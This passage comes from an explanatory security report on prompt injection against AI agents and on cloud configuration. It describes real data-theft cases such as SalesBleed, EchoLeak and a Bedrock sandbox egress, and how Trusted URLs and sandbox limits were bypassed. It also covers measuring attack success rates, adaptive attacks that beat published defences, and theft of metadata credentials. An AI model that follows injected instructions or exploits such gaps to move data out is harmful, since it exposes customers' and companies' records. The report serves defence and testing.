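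Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. The demonstration took place in a research environment, according to the Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). The agent could read existing customers' accounts as well as new enquiries, and Zenity says agents of this type can typically reach accounts, contacts and more. An agent limited to enquiries would have had much less to leak, so least privilege would have reduced the damage even without stopping the injection.

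Salesforce already had a control meant to prevent such a theft. In 2025, other researchers demonstrated an earlier Agentforce leak, ForcedLeak, which Ravia called a variant of EchoLeak (The Hacker News, 2025). Willison (2025) reports that Salesforce's list of approved sites was out of date, and that the company corrected it and then added Trusted URLs, which stops agents from producing links to unapproved sites. The SalesBleed researchers got past Trusted URLs in two ways, one involving images in the agent's answers and the other link previews in Slack, a workplace chat service. As 三村 points out, Trusted URLs is an extra layer of defence and doesn't prevent the injection itself.

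Besides enabling data theft, SalesBleed meant an injected agent could post phishing messages in a company's own Slack channels, where colleagues would be inclined to trust them. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 Salesforce began requiring human confirmation for standard Agentforce actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, to reduce the risk from injection. A year later, Zenity found some Slack actions that still didn't require confirmation or show which user was behind a message.

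Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. According to 三村's timeline, it confirmed the fix to Trusted URLs on 19 August, a label identifying the person behind each Slack message on 20 August, and mandatory confirmation before posting on 21 September, 16 weeks after the report. Poireault writes that Salesforce remedied the flaws on 18 August, but that date covers only the Trusted URLs fix. 三村 found no CVE number for SalesBleed, so a company that tracks flaws by CVE number is more likely to miss it.

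In all four cases, the vendor had a control meant to stop data from leaving, and researchers found a gap in it. Such controls are still worthwhile, because an attacker has to find a gap before stealing anything, but each covers only certain channels. PromptArmor, a company that assesses the risks of AI products, notes that removing links from an agent's output doesn't restrict the agent's use of tools, which needs other defences such as human approval. A business that relies on blocking outgoing data has to find every channel, including previews and other convenience features that are easy to overlook.

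### Demonstrating a leak with test data

If testers prove a leak by sending a real customer's address to an outside server, they cause a data breach themselves. The shop's permission doesn't change that, because the customer never agreed to the test. Testers therefore need to demonstrate the leak by sending only invented data along the route a real theft would take.

For the kitchen shop, the testers would set up a copy of the application with the same model, filters, permissions and network rules as the live one, but no real customers. They would fill its database with fictional people and put a different random string in each record. They would use one test account as the attacker's, with no more access than a stranger has, to post a product review containing the injection. They would use another as a customer's, to ask an ordinary question about the product.

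The testers would also run the server that receives the data, and limit who can read its logs. If a fictional customer's string appears in those logs, the data has travelled all the way from the shop's records to the server. The shop's own logs should then show which record the assistant looked up, what text it had read beforehand and how the data left.

The network address behind a request doesn't reliably show where the request came from. Reddy and Gujral note that in EchoLeak the attacker's log could have shown either the victim's address or one belonging to Microsoft. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by using a new string for each run and each route by which data could leave.

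Testers also need to repeat the test without the injection in the review. If the string still arrives, something else is sending the data out, perhaps a badly designed feature that would leak it without any attacker. Testers can then restore the injection and remove one of Willison's conditions at a time, for example by taking away the assistant's access to customer records. The shop can then see which change stops the leak and whether the assistant still works well enough afterwards.

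The test review should never go on the live website, even for a few minutes, because a real customer's assistant might read it and send that customer's data to the testers' server. The same applies to public bug reports, shared documents and any other place where strangers' agents may find the text.

Outside researchers usually can't run their own copy of a product such as Copilot, because the vendor runs it. They can test it with accounts in an organisation of their own, filled with invented emails and files, under the vendor's rules for security testing. They should stop once a single marker has arrived, report the flaw privately and wait for a fix before publishing. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and published its findings in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

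A small demonstration can support a serious finding. The attack that Varonis describes step by step takes the title of one email and sends it to a server that logs the request. An email title can contain a security code, so even this could help an attacker get into an account. Varonis also lists other data an attacker could take, including salary information and acquisition plans, but it infers this from what an employee can open. The inference is reasonable, but taking one title doesn't prove that an attacker could take thousands of documents, or do so before anyone noticed.

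The test copy may also differ from the live application. If the testers gave the copy broader permissions for convenience, the leak may not exist in the live application, and if they gave it narrower ones, they may have missed a worse leak. The report should therefore list the permissions, network rules and filters for both environments, so that the shop can check whether the conditions for the leak also exist in the live application, where its customers' data is.

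The demonstration also can't show whether someone has already used the flaw. To check, the shop has to search its old logs for reviews containing instructions, lookups that no customer asked for and requests to unfamiliar sites. If it didn't keep those logs, it may never find out.

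## How reliable a red-team finding is

A leak that testers have demonstrated once is real, but the kitchen shop also needs to know how likely it is to happen again. Models usually pick each token at random from several likely ones, so the same attack can work on one try and fail on another.

### One success or one refusal

A single success proves that a failure is possible, and sometimes that is all the shop needs to know. If a test customer's address has reached an outside server, there is a flaw to fix, however often the attack works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof" and exempts it from most of the paper's criticisms of success rates. But one success in one try is weak evidence of how often an attack works, because an attack that works 5% of the time will occasionally work on the first try.

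A single refusal is even weaker evidence. In the example finding for the kitchen shop, 6 of 40 attempts (15%) obtained another customer's address. If a developer then rewrites the system prompt and retries the attack once, the retry will fail 85% of the time even if the rewrite did nothing. Forty failures in a row would be much better evidence, since at the old rate that would happen in only about one of every 670 sets of 40 attempts. But if the rewrite had cut the rate to 5%, all forty attempts would still fail about 13% of the time. The original 15% is also imprecise, because with only 40 attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%.

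An attack can also fail because the agent can't do what the attacker wants. In *AUTOPI*, a paper on automated prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) checked for this by giving an agent each attacker's task directly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't complete a task in 50 such runs, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted, and a more capable model in the same application might complete the task.

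### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate, or successes divided by attempts, depends on what testers count as a success and as an attempt. In the 2026 Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In about half of those, it also hid the action from the user, as most scenarios required for success, so Dziemian and colleagues arrived at an attack success rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company that wants to prevent the action whether or not the user notices.

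The choice of denominator matters just as much. The Arena's overall success rate was 3.2% across all attempts. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, after seeing how the agent had responded, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded.

An average success rate can also combine goals that have little in common. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average was 57%, but the agent ran a malicious program much more often than it carried out the large-scale theft. A company deciding what to fix needs the rate for each task, because the average gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand.

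Some goals that testers label harmful aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks were especially good at getting OpenAI's models to break the company's ban on political uses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examined the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and wouldn't in two. A high success rate on such requests mostly reflects how the testers chose them.

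### The arithmetic of repetition

As with attempts to extract memorised text, if each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The Arena's rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% per try, which would give a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 8.5%, which would give an 83% chance in 20 tries. Low rates therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can send hundreds of emails for almost nothing.

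The same arithmetic can make a jailbreak look better than it is, because much of its measured success may come from repeated attempts. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but their method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. With 392 attempts, even a method that works on 1% of attempts would succeed on 98% of requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* also reports a test in which researchers sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the model's randomness turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

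Real tries are not independent, however, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success when *p* is an average over targets of different difficulty. If each try has a 1% chance of breaking half the targets and no chance of breaking the other half, the average is 0.5%. The formula then gives a 63% chance of breaking a randomly chosen target in 200 tries, but the actual chance is 43%.

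The Arena results show a gap of this kind. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, roughly 324 per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. Uneven effort may explain part of this, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated its five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas 25 independent tries with a 57% chance each would almost always produce at least one success. At least one of the tasks must have had a success rate far below the average.

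The formula gives too low a figure when attackers learn from their failures. Someone who can see why an attack failed will change the next one, so the hundredth try may be much better than the first. The figure can also be too high if a defender blocks a sender after a few suspicious emails.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, but on the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. Opus 4.5's average attack success rate of 0.5% therefore greatly understates the danger of an attack already known to work. For a specific finding, the shop should ask for the success rate of that exact attack over repeated runs.

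### Errors by automated judges

Red teams often use a language model to judge whether attacks succeeded, because reading thousands of transcripts takes people too long. The judge can miss real successes and count failures as successes. If the true success rate is *a*, and the judge recognises a share *T* of the successes and wrongly counts a share *F* of the failures as successes, the measured rate will average *Ta* + *F*(1 − *a*).

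A judge's errors can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In a hypothetical example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. On the first system, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, which gives 60%. Using the same judge for both systems, or quoting its overall accuracy, doesn't solve the problem.

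False successes matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose an attack works 0.5% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 2% of failures as successes. The measured success rate will be about 2.4%, and roughly four in five reported successes will be false. If the red team forwards them all, the shop's developers will spend most of their time on these reports investigating attacks that failed.

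Judges make different errors on different systems. Two kinds of judge often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Some jailbreaks confuse the target into producing nonsense, which judges can mistake for a forbidden answer. An automated attacker that learns from a judge's scores may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore checked their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of defences against jailbreaks and injections.

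Checking for an observable event is safer when there is one, because no judge has to interpret the assistant's reply. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, a program inspects the simulated accounts after each run to see whether the attacker achieved their goal. The kitchen shop's testers do the same when they look for a planted string in a server's log or check the payment records.

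A program can recognise only the events its author anticipated, so it may miss an agent that sends the right file to the wrong address. Some failures also leave no event to check, such as biased advice or an agent's silence about what it has done. In the Arena, a language model judged concealment using a pass mark that the organisers had based on earlier contests and not tuned on the new data. For goals such as concealment, people should label a sample of replies from each system so that the testers can estimate and correct for the judge's errors on that system.

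### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set is easy to run and useful for checking whether an old flaw has returned after an update. But developers may have trained their model on those attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker can try something else.

CAISI and red teamers from UK AISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace, one of four settings in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The team then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks it had held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about a particular company's system. The model is old, but testing a newer one only with existing attacks could understate its risk in the same way.

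The broadest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences, including special instructions, extra training, filters and checks meant to be hidden from attackers. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed attacks or general-purpose attack programs. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a selected subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

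Ordinary criminals won't necessarily achieve these rates. The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Comparing one search program with hundreds of people combined also favours the people. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks, but their results show that a near-zero rate on a fixed test is poor evidence that a defence will withstand someone who studies it. A test can prove that a defence is broken, but if the attack fails, other testers, or the same ones with a larger budget, might still succeed.

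Even an adaptive attacker can miss attacks that would work. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the model resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to focus on one technique, the model resisted in only 36%, so the general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

### Duplicate findings

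Designers reward automated attackers for success, so the attackers keep reusing whatever works and often miss other techniques. Two papers from November 2026 measured this repetition in different ways.

Damianakis and Psounis's AutoPI system uses a catalogue of 34 injection techniques divided into 132 variants. For each scenario, a language model writes one attack per variant and reworks those that fail. To measure variety, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful attack three times, without information about which system had produced it. They generally counted a technique if at least two of the three labels matched.

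Researchers compared AutoPI with three other attackers, including Climbing the Hill, which had learned from many rounds of practice. With the same computing budget, Climbing the Hill succeeded in 84.1% of AgentDojo scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 42.9% for AutoPI's broadest search. But AutoPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, while Climbing the Hill succeeded with 21, even when it had extra attempts. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority.

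The size of AutoPI's lead in variety is less certain, because the researchers measured variety with the same catalogue that guides AutoPI's search. Over equal numbers of successes, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner, the note-keeping attacker tested on the Arena scenarios, averaged 20.4. A measure that didn't use the catalogue gave mixed results. The comparison still shows that one attacker can break far more scenarios than another while revealing fewer kinds of weakness.

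*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects training. It ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used two methods to retrain copies of the model on each collection, and did the same with Llama 3.1 8B. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and imitation taught it to act as it would have without the attack.

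The researchers tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks that were absent from the training. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE, their own system.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
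| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collections produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. Zorz reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are not typical.

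The table also compares trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that training made an agent worse than an untrained one. An earlier experiment cited by Damianakis and Psounis comes closer to showing harm. Training an agent on additional attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

He et al. suspect that PISmith's extra attacks were mostly new wordings of a few strategies, so the agent learned to resist only those strategies and little else. To test this, they had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into vectors, *X*, and looked for a small set of building blocks, *D*, that reproduce them when combined with weights *Γ*. They did this by minimising ½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + α‖*Γ*‖₁. The squared term measures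 how badly the blocks reproduce the descriptions, and the term with α penalises using many blocks for one description. Two attacks with the same strategy but different wording should then share the same blocks.

A language model then rated how well the blocks from each collection explained attacks that neither attacker had produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score for Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. Both attackers kept finding attacks that worked, but these added little that was new.

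PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward when a successful attack is poorly explained by the strategies it has already found. Its score reached about 0.6, and its attacks produced the least vulnerable agent in all four comparisons. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Variety is a plausible explanation for the better results, but the collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled them. The researchers also didn't check the language model's ratings against human judgement.

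Training that lowers a model's hijacking rate can also reduce how much useful work it does. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B completed 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. PIPETTE's full training method avoided this loss by also rewarding the individual steps that helped finish the user's task.

The kitchen shop's developers should therefore group successful attacks by technique before deciding how many problems they have. They should also leave some techniques out of any retraining and test the retrained assistant on them, because a fix that works only against the techniques used in training hasn't generalised.

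## How cloud configuration changes what an attacker can do

In the example finding for the kitchen shop, 6 of 40 attempts obtained another customer's address. If the shop ran the same assistant in a different cloud account, the model would probably make the same mistake about as often, but the mistake could expose one order, the whole customer database or nothing, depending on the account's settings.

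### Who can reach the assistant

The shop's endpoint is public, so anyone on the internet can attempt the attack. If the assistant accepted requests only from the company network, the attacker would have to be an employee or someone who had already broken in. Requiring a login keeps out fewer people, because anyone can register as a customer. Its main benefit is that the application can identify each user and block requests for anyone else's orders.

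A login also lets the shop suspend an account that keeps attacking. An attack that works 15% of the time has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so suspension after ten suspicious messages would usually come too late. For an attack that works 0.5% of the time, the same policy would limit the chance of a success to about 5% per account.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs agents for its customers through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a feature from August 2026 that limits how many requests each caller can send per second or per minute. This slows an attacker down but doesn't cap the total number of tries. If the limiter temporarily fails, AWS lets the affected requests through so that customers don't lose service.

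AgentCore customers can put a gateway in front of an agent to check logins and apply rules, but an attacker who can contact the agent directly avoids those checks. Since June 2026, customers have been able to make an agent accept requests only from its gateway. In November, AWS added policies that let a company restrict access to all its AgentCore resources at once, so its security no longer depends on each team configuring its own agent correctly.

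None of these settings stops indirect injection. Only employees could use Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the EchoLeak attack reached it through an outsider's email.

### Guardrails and rules for tools

A guardrail is often a separate component that developers have to attach, so two endpoints running the same model can have different protection. Testers therefore need to repeat an attack on each configuration.

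Where a guardrail runs also affects whether an attacker can bypass it. Since June 2026, AgentCore customers have been able to run guardrails at the gateway to check traffic between an agent and its tools for injection attempts, harmful content and sensitive data. These guardrails run outside the agent's code, so an agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions can't skip them. They cover only tools connected through the gateway, so AWS's claim that they cover every new tool automatically holds only if developers connect every tool that way. Like any classifier, they can also misjudge the text they check.

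Fixed rules about actions are more dependable because applying them doesn't require interpreting language. AgentCore customers can specify which tools an agent may use and under what conditions. Since September 2026, some have also been able to run their own code before each tool call to block calls that break a rule. The kitchen shop could enforce its refund limit this way.

An agent's tools can change without anyone at the shop deciding to change them. AgentCore offers default settings that give an agent whichever model AWS currently recommends, plus built-in tools that can retrieve web pages and access files. AWS warns that these defaults can change and advises customers who need a fixed boundary to specify the model and tools themselves. If they don't, a finding that was harmless when reported could become serious later because the agent has gained a new tool.

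### How programs get temporary credentials

A tool that looks up orders has to prove its identity to the database. If its developers stored a permanent key in the program, anyone who copied the program could use the key until somebody revoked it. Cloud providers avoid this risk by supplying temporary credentials through a metadata service, which programs on a cloud machine can contact at an internal address.

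The customer first assigns a role to the machine, such as one that may read the table of orders. A program on the machine then requests credentials from the metadata service, which returns a temporary token. The program attaches this token to its request to the database, and the cloud provider checks whether the role has permission for that request. When the token is about to expire, the program requests another, so nobody has to store a password.

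The metadata service identifies the machine but not the program making the request, so a malicious program can obtain the same credentials as a legitimate one on that machine. This risk existed long before AI agents, but agents make it more pressing because many write and run code, and an attacker's text may influence what they write.

AgentCore runs agents in small virtual machines, each with a metadata service like the one on an ordinary AWS server. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can get the credentials for the agent's role. It adds that this access doesn't depend on the network mode. Cutting off the machine's internet access doesn't block the metadata service, because the machine reaches it internally.

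AWS has since made one kind of credential theft harder. According to Gebala, a cloud engineer who writes about AWS security, a newer version of AgentCore's metadata service became the default on 14 February 2026. Services of this type require a program to get a session token before it can request credentials. This helps against an attacker who can only trick a program into fetching an address, but not against one who can run code on the machine, because that code can request the token too.

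The role's permissions limit the damage an attacker could do with its credentials. AWS gives an example of a suitably narrow role, which can read and write files in one named storage bucket (a container for files in cloud storage). An attacker with that role could steal or overwrite those files, which might still be serious, but couldn't open the customer database or any other bucket. If the role could read every bucket in the account, the same injection would expose them all.

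AWS also advises that an agent's role should have no more privileges than the people who can use the agent. Otherwise, a user can get the agent to do things the user isn't allowed to do. This advice is hard to apply to a public assistant, because an anonymous visitor has no right to read any orders, and an assistant with equally few rights couldn't look one up. One solution, which AgentCore has supported since April 2026, is for the assistant to act with the rights of the logged-in customer. This prevents one customer from reading another's records, though an indirect injection could still steal whatever the logged-in customer can see.

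### Unit 42's Vertex AI study

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) examined how far an attacker could get with an agent's default identity on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications (now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform). The researchers wrote a malicious agent whose tool collected credentials from the metadata service, and deployed it themselves. The study therefore measures the damage an attacker could do after gaining control of an agent, but it doesn't show an outsider taking over a legitimate agent with a prompt.

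The credentials belonged to a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages so its services can work inside a customer's project (Google Cloud's basic unit for grouping resources and permissions). Google had given this identity broad permissions by default. The table shows what the researchers could do with it.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| The customer's storage buckets | Could list and read everything in the project |
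| Google's private software images for running agents | Could download them, although ordinary customer accounts couldn't |
| Google-managed storage for this agent | Could read its deployment files |
| Another internal Google bucket, named in those files | Access denied |
| The customer's Gmail, Calendar and Drive | Blocked by default because the identity lacked permission |
| Google's production software images | Google confirmed that the identity couldn't alter them |

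The first result is the most serious for a customer. The storage permissions that Unit 42 highlights allow reading and listing, so an attacker could copy every file but would need other permissions to change or delete any. The harm would depend on what the company kept in the project. The flaw would do little damage if the project held only product photographs, but it could cause a major breach if the project also held payroll files or database backups.

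Google applies two checks to requests for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which are part of Google Workspace. A token's scopes determine which Google services it can be used with, and the identity's permissions determine what it may do there. The default scopes included Workspace and customers couldn't narrow them, but the identity had no Workspace permissions, so the second check still blocked access. Unit 42 considers the broad scopes a latent risk. If an administrator later granted the missing permissions, the scopes wouldn't block access.

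Google revised its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses and what they can access. It also recommended that customers replace the default identity with a custom service account that has only the permissions they grant it. Unit 42 reported that Google had also changed the process for deploying agents, so the researchers' original code might no longer work. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* also describes the revised documentation as Google's main response. Documentation protects only customers who read it and act on it, so a company with an older agent should check which identity that agent uses.

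Google found that nobody could alter the production images, which many customers' agents depend on. If an attacker could have changed one, a single compromised agent might have endangered other companies. The demonstrated damage to customers instead stayed within the project where the malicious agent ran.

A real attacker would first need a way to control an agent. Unit 42 suggests that someone could publish a malicious agent as a useful ready-made one and wait for companies to deploy it. Outsiders can also sometimes get in through text alone. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how researchers used an injection in a public GitHub issue, along with a leaked credentials file and a faulty restriction on tools, to gain editing rights over a Google Cloud project. That attack affected a different Google product, so it doesn't supply the first step missing from the Vertex AI study,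 but it shows that such a step is realistic.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a further safeguard. Developers can now give each agent its own identity, which by default can access little more than that agent's logs, model, sessions and memories. The agent's tokens work only with a certificate held in its intended runtime, so an attacker can't use a copied token elsewhere. Google Cloud adds that, unlike service accounts, these identities have no long-lived keys to steal and aren't shared between programs by default.

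An attacker who controls the agent can still use these tokens inside the runtime without copying them, so the customer has to keep the agent's permissions narrow even with this protection. Developers can also turn off the link between token and certificate, though Google strongly discourages it.

### Where an agent can send data

Blocking egress removes a way out for the data, which is one of the three conditions for a leak. It also makes it harder for an attacker to send commands to a compromised machine or download more malicious software.

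AgentCore's code interpreter, a tool in which agents run code, has three network modes. According to AWS's *Resource management*, sandbox mode gives the tool limited access to AWS services, including storage, while public mode gives it access to the internet. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer controls. This can keep the tool off the public internet but also let it reach internal databases and other private services. VPC mode can therefore make it harder for an attacker to get data out while putting more data within reach, which is another reason to keep the role's permissions narrow.

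The "sandbox" mode of AWS Bedrock's Code Interpreter provides less isolation than its name suggested. In March 2026, researchers at Phantom Labs announced that they had moved data out of it using a basic network function that stays active in that mode (Infosecurity Magazine, *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*). Their attack started with instructions hidden in a data file, which influenced the code the agent wrote. The interpreter still reported that it had no network access.

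AWS judged this to be intended behaviour and, instead of issuing a patch, changed its documentation to say that sandbox mode provides limited external access. A security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine advised companies to move interpreters that handle critical data to VPC mode. The shop's red team should try to send out a harmless test string and check whether it arrives, rather than record egress as blocked because of a setting's name.

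The role also determined how much data an attacker could take this way. The researchers listed storage buckets and read whole files, including some with credentials and financial information. In some configurations, an interpreter could inherit a default role with read access to every bucket in the account and full access to the service where companies store passwords and keys. A less permissive role would have greatly reduced the data an attacker could send out, even with the same gap in the network.

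### Which records are within reach

An agent can expose only the data its identity and network settings allow it to read. The kitchen shop could keep its marketing photographs, orders and payroll in separate projects, so that a broad role in one project wouldn't automatically cover the others. It could also give each program within a project its own narrow role.

Google Cloud documents this option for customers who train their own models on its platform. The platform's default service agent has access to Cloud Storage and BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large tables. A custom service account can restrict a job to one bucket or one table. However, for batch jobs, which process many inputs at once, the platform still uses the default service agent to read data from both services, even if the customer has set up a custom account. Google also allows at most 20 custom accounts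 per project, region and service, so a company with more workloads than that has to share accounts or divide its projects.

Deleting old data reduces the damage too. Since October 2026, AgentCore customers have been able to set an expiry date for records in an agent's long-term memory. If the shop's assistant keeps conversations for 30 days, an attacker who reaches its memory can't read last year's complaints. A shorter period would give attackers less to steal, but the assistant would lose its records of returning customers sooner.

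### Isolation between users, agents and companies

Many customers may use the shop's assistant at once, and the application has to keep their data apart. Giving each conversation its own role would work but would be tedious to manage. In October 2026, AWS added a way for conversations to share a role while each can access only its own data. A feature from November lets an agent use a storage bucket as if it were a local folder. The developer can give each session its own folder or have all sessions share one. In a shared folder, an injection in one customer's session might expose another customer's files or leave malicious text that another session will read.

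A company's agents also need to be isolated from each other. In April 2026, Unit 42 published a study of AWS's toolkit for quickly setting up AgentCore agents. The toolkit created a role for each new agent, but the role's permissions covered the whole account. An attacker who controlled one agent could download the software images of others, run code through interpreters with greater privileges and call more powerful agents.

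The attacker could also read or alter another agent's memories, but needed the memory's identifier. Unit 42 found that the downloaded images could contain these identifiers, so one excessive permission could give the attacker the information needed to use another. A review that considered each permission separately might have missed this. AWS told Unit 42 that such roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. As in the Vertex AI study, the researchers started from a compromised agent and examined what it could reach.

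Narrow roles don't help if agents share an insecure machine. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building customer service chatbots. Developers could add their own code to a chatbot through the Code Blocks feature. Google ran this code in an environment shared by every chatbot in the project that used the feature, and Varonis found that code from one chatbot could alter the environment for all of them.

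Permission to edit one such chatbot was enough for an attacker to read live conversations in the others and make those chatbots send messages the attacker chose, such as a request to re-enter a password. If the kitchen shop had let an outside agency edit a recipe chatbot in the same project as its support assistant, someone at the agency could have read customers' complaints. If the chatbots had been in separate projects, they would not have been connected through a shared environment.

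The realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. A stranger on the internet couldn't have carried out the attack, as The Hacker News (2026) points out. The attack didn't involve deceiving a model, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented it. A permission that appeared to cover editing a chatbot's content in practice let its holder run code alongside every other chatbot that used the feature.

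Varonis found two further weaknesses in the shared environment. The environment had unrestricted internet access, even when the customer had set up Google's controls to stop data leaving its project, because Google ran it outside the boundary that those controls protect. It also gave code access to a metadata service, which returned credentials for one of Google's own accounts. These credentials had few privileges, so The Hacker News judged the direct risk limited. In the Vertex AI study, credentials from a metadata service had broader permissions and gave access to every storage bucket in the project.

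Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson said the company had fully mitigated the problem, knew of no customer compromise and required no action from customers. However, Varonis writes that it and Google recommend checking past changes to chatbots. Customers don't need to install the repair, but they may still want to know whether anyone used the flaw before the repair.

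Google did not assign a CVE number to this flaw, but another serious flaw in the same service has one. *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a missing authorisation check in Dialogflow CX that could have let a logged-in user with certain roles take over a whole project. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Google patched it in March 2026, and again customers didn't have to do anything.

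### What the logs record

Logs don't stop an attack, but they can help the company notice it, end it sooner and work out afterwards what the attacker took. A finding is more serious if the logs would miss the attack, because the attack could then continue for months.

In the Dialogflow CX case, customers' logs didn't record the change to the shared environment or the code that the attacker added. An attacker could also restore the chatbot's original settings, so the console would look normal while the malicious code continued to run. A different log recorded the initial edit, if the customer had kept that log. Varonis advises checking it for edits by unusual users, from unfamiliar network addresses or at odd times.

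A customer that finds nothing in its own logs therefore has only weak evidence that nothing happened. Google's brief statement doesn't describe what the company checked.

When an attacker uses an agent's stolen credentials, the cloud provider's logs record the actions under the agent's name. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* describes an automatic alert for unusual behaviour. AgentCore agents normally use only a few AWS services, such as those for running models and storing logs, so the alert fires when an agent's role successfully uses some other service for the first time. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, suggests that investigators then check whether the request came from an outside network.

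The alert will fire when a developer legitimately connects an agent to a new service, and it may miss an attacker who misuses a service the agent already uses every day. If the kitchen shop's assistant routinely reads customer records, stealing them will look much like ordinary work. The shop would also need to watch for changes in volume, such as an assistant that normally reads one order per conversation suddenly reading thousands. The alert also works only if the company sends its AWS logs to Elastic.

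More detailed identities make these investigations easier. When an agent with one of Google's new identities acts for a user, the logs can show both the agent and the user. If the shop had turned logging on, it could tell whether one customer's session had caused a suspicious lookup.

### How common risky settings are

The available figures come mostly from companies that sell cloud security products. They measure different things, so the table gives the basis of each.

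| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz, 2026 | Cloud environments with managed AI services | 81% |
| Wiz, 2026 | Cloud environments with self-hosted AI software | 90% |
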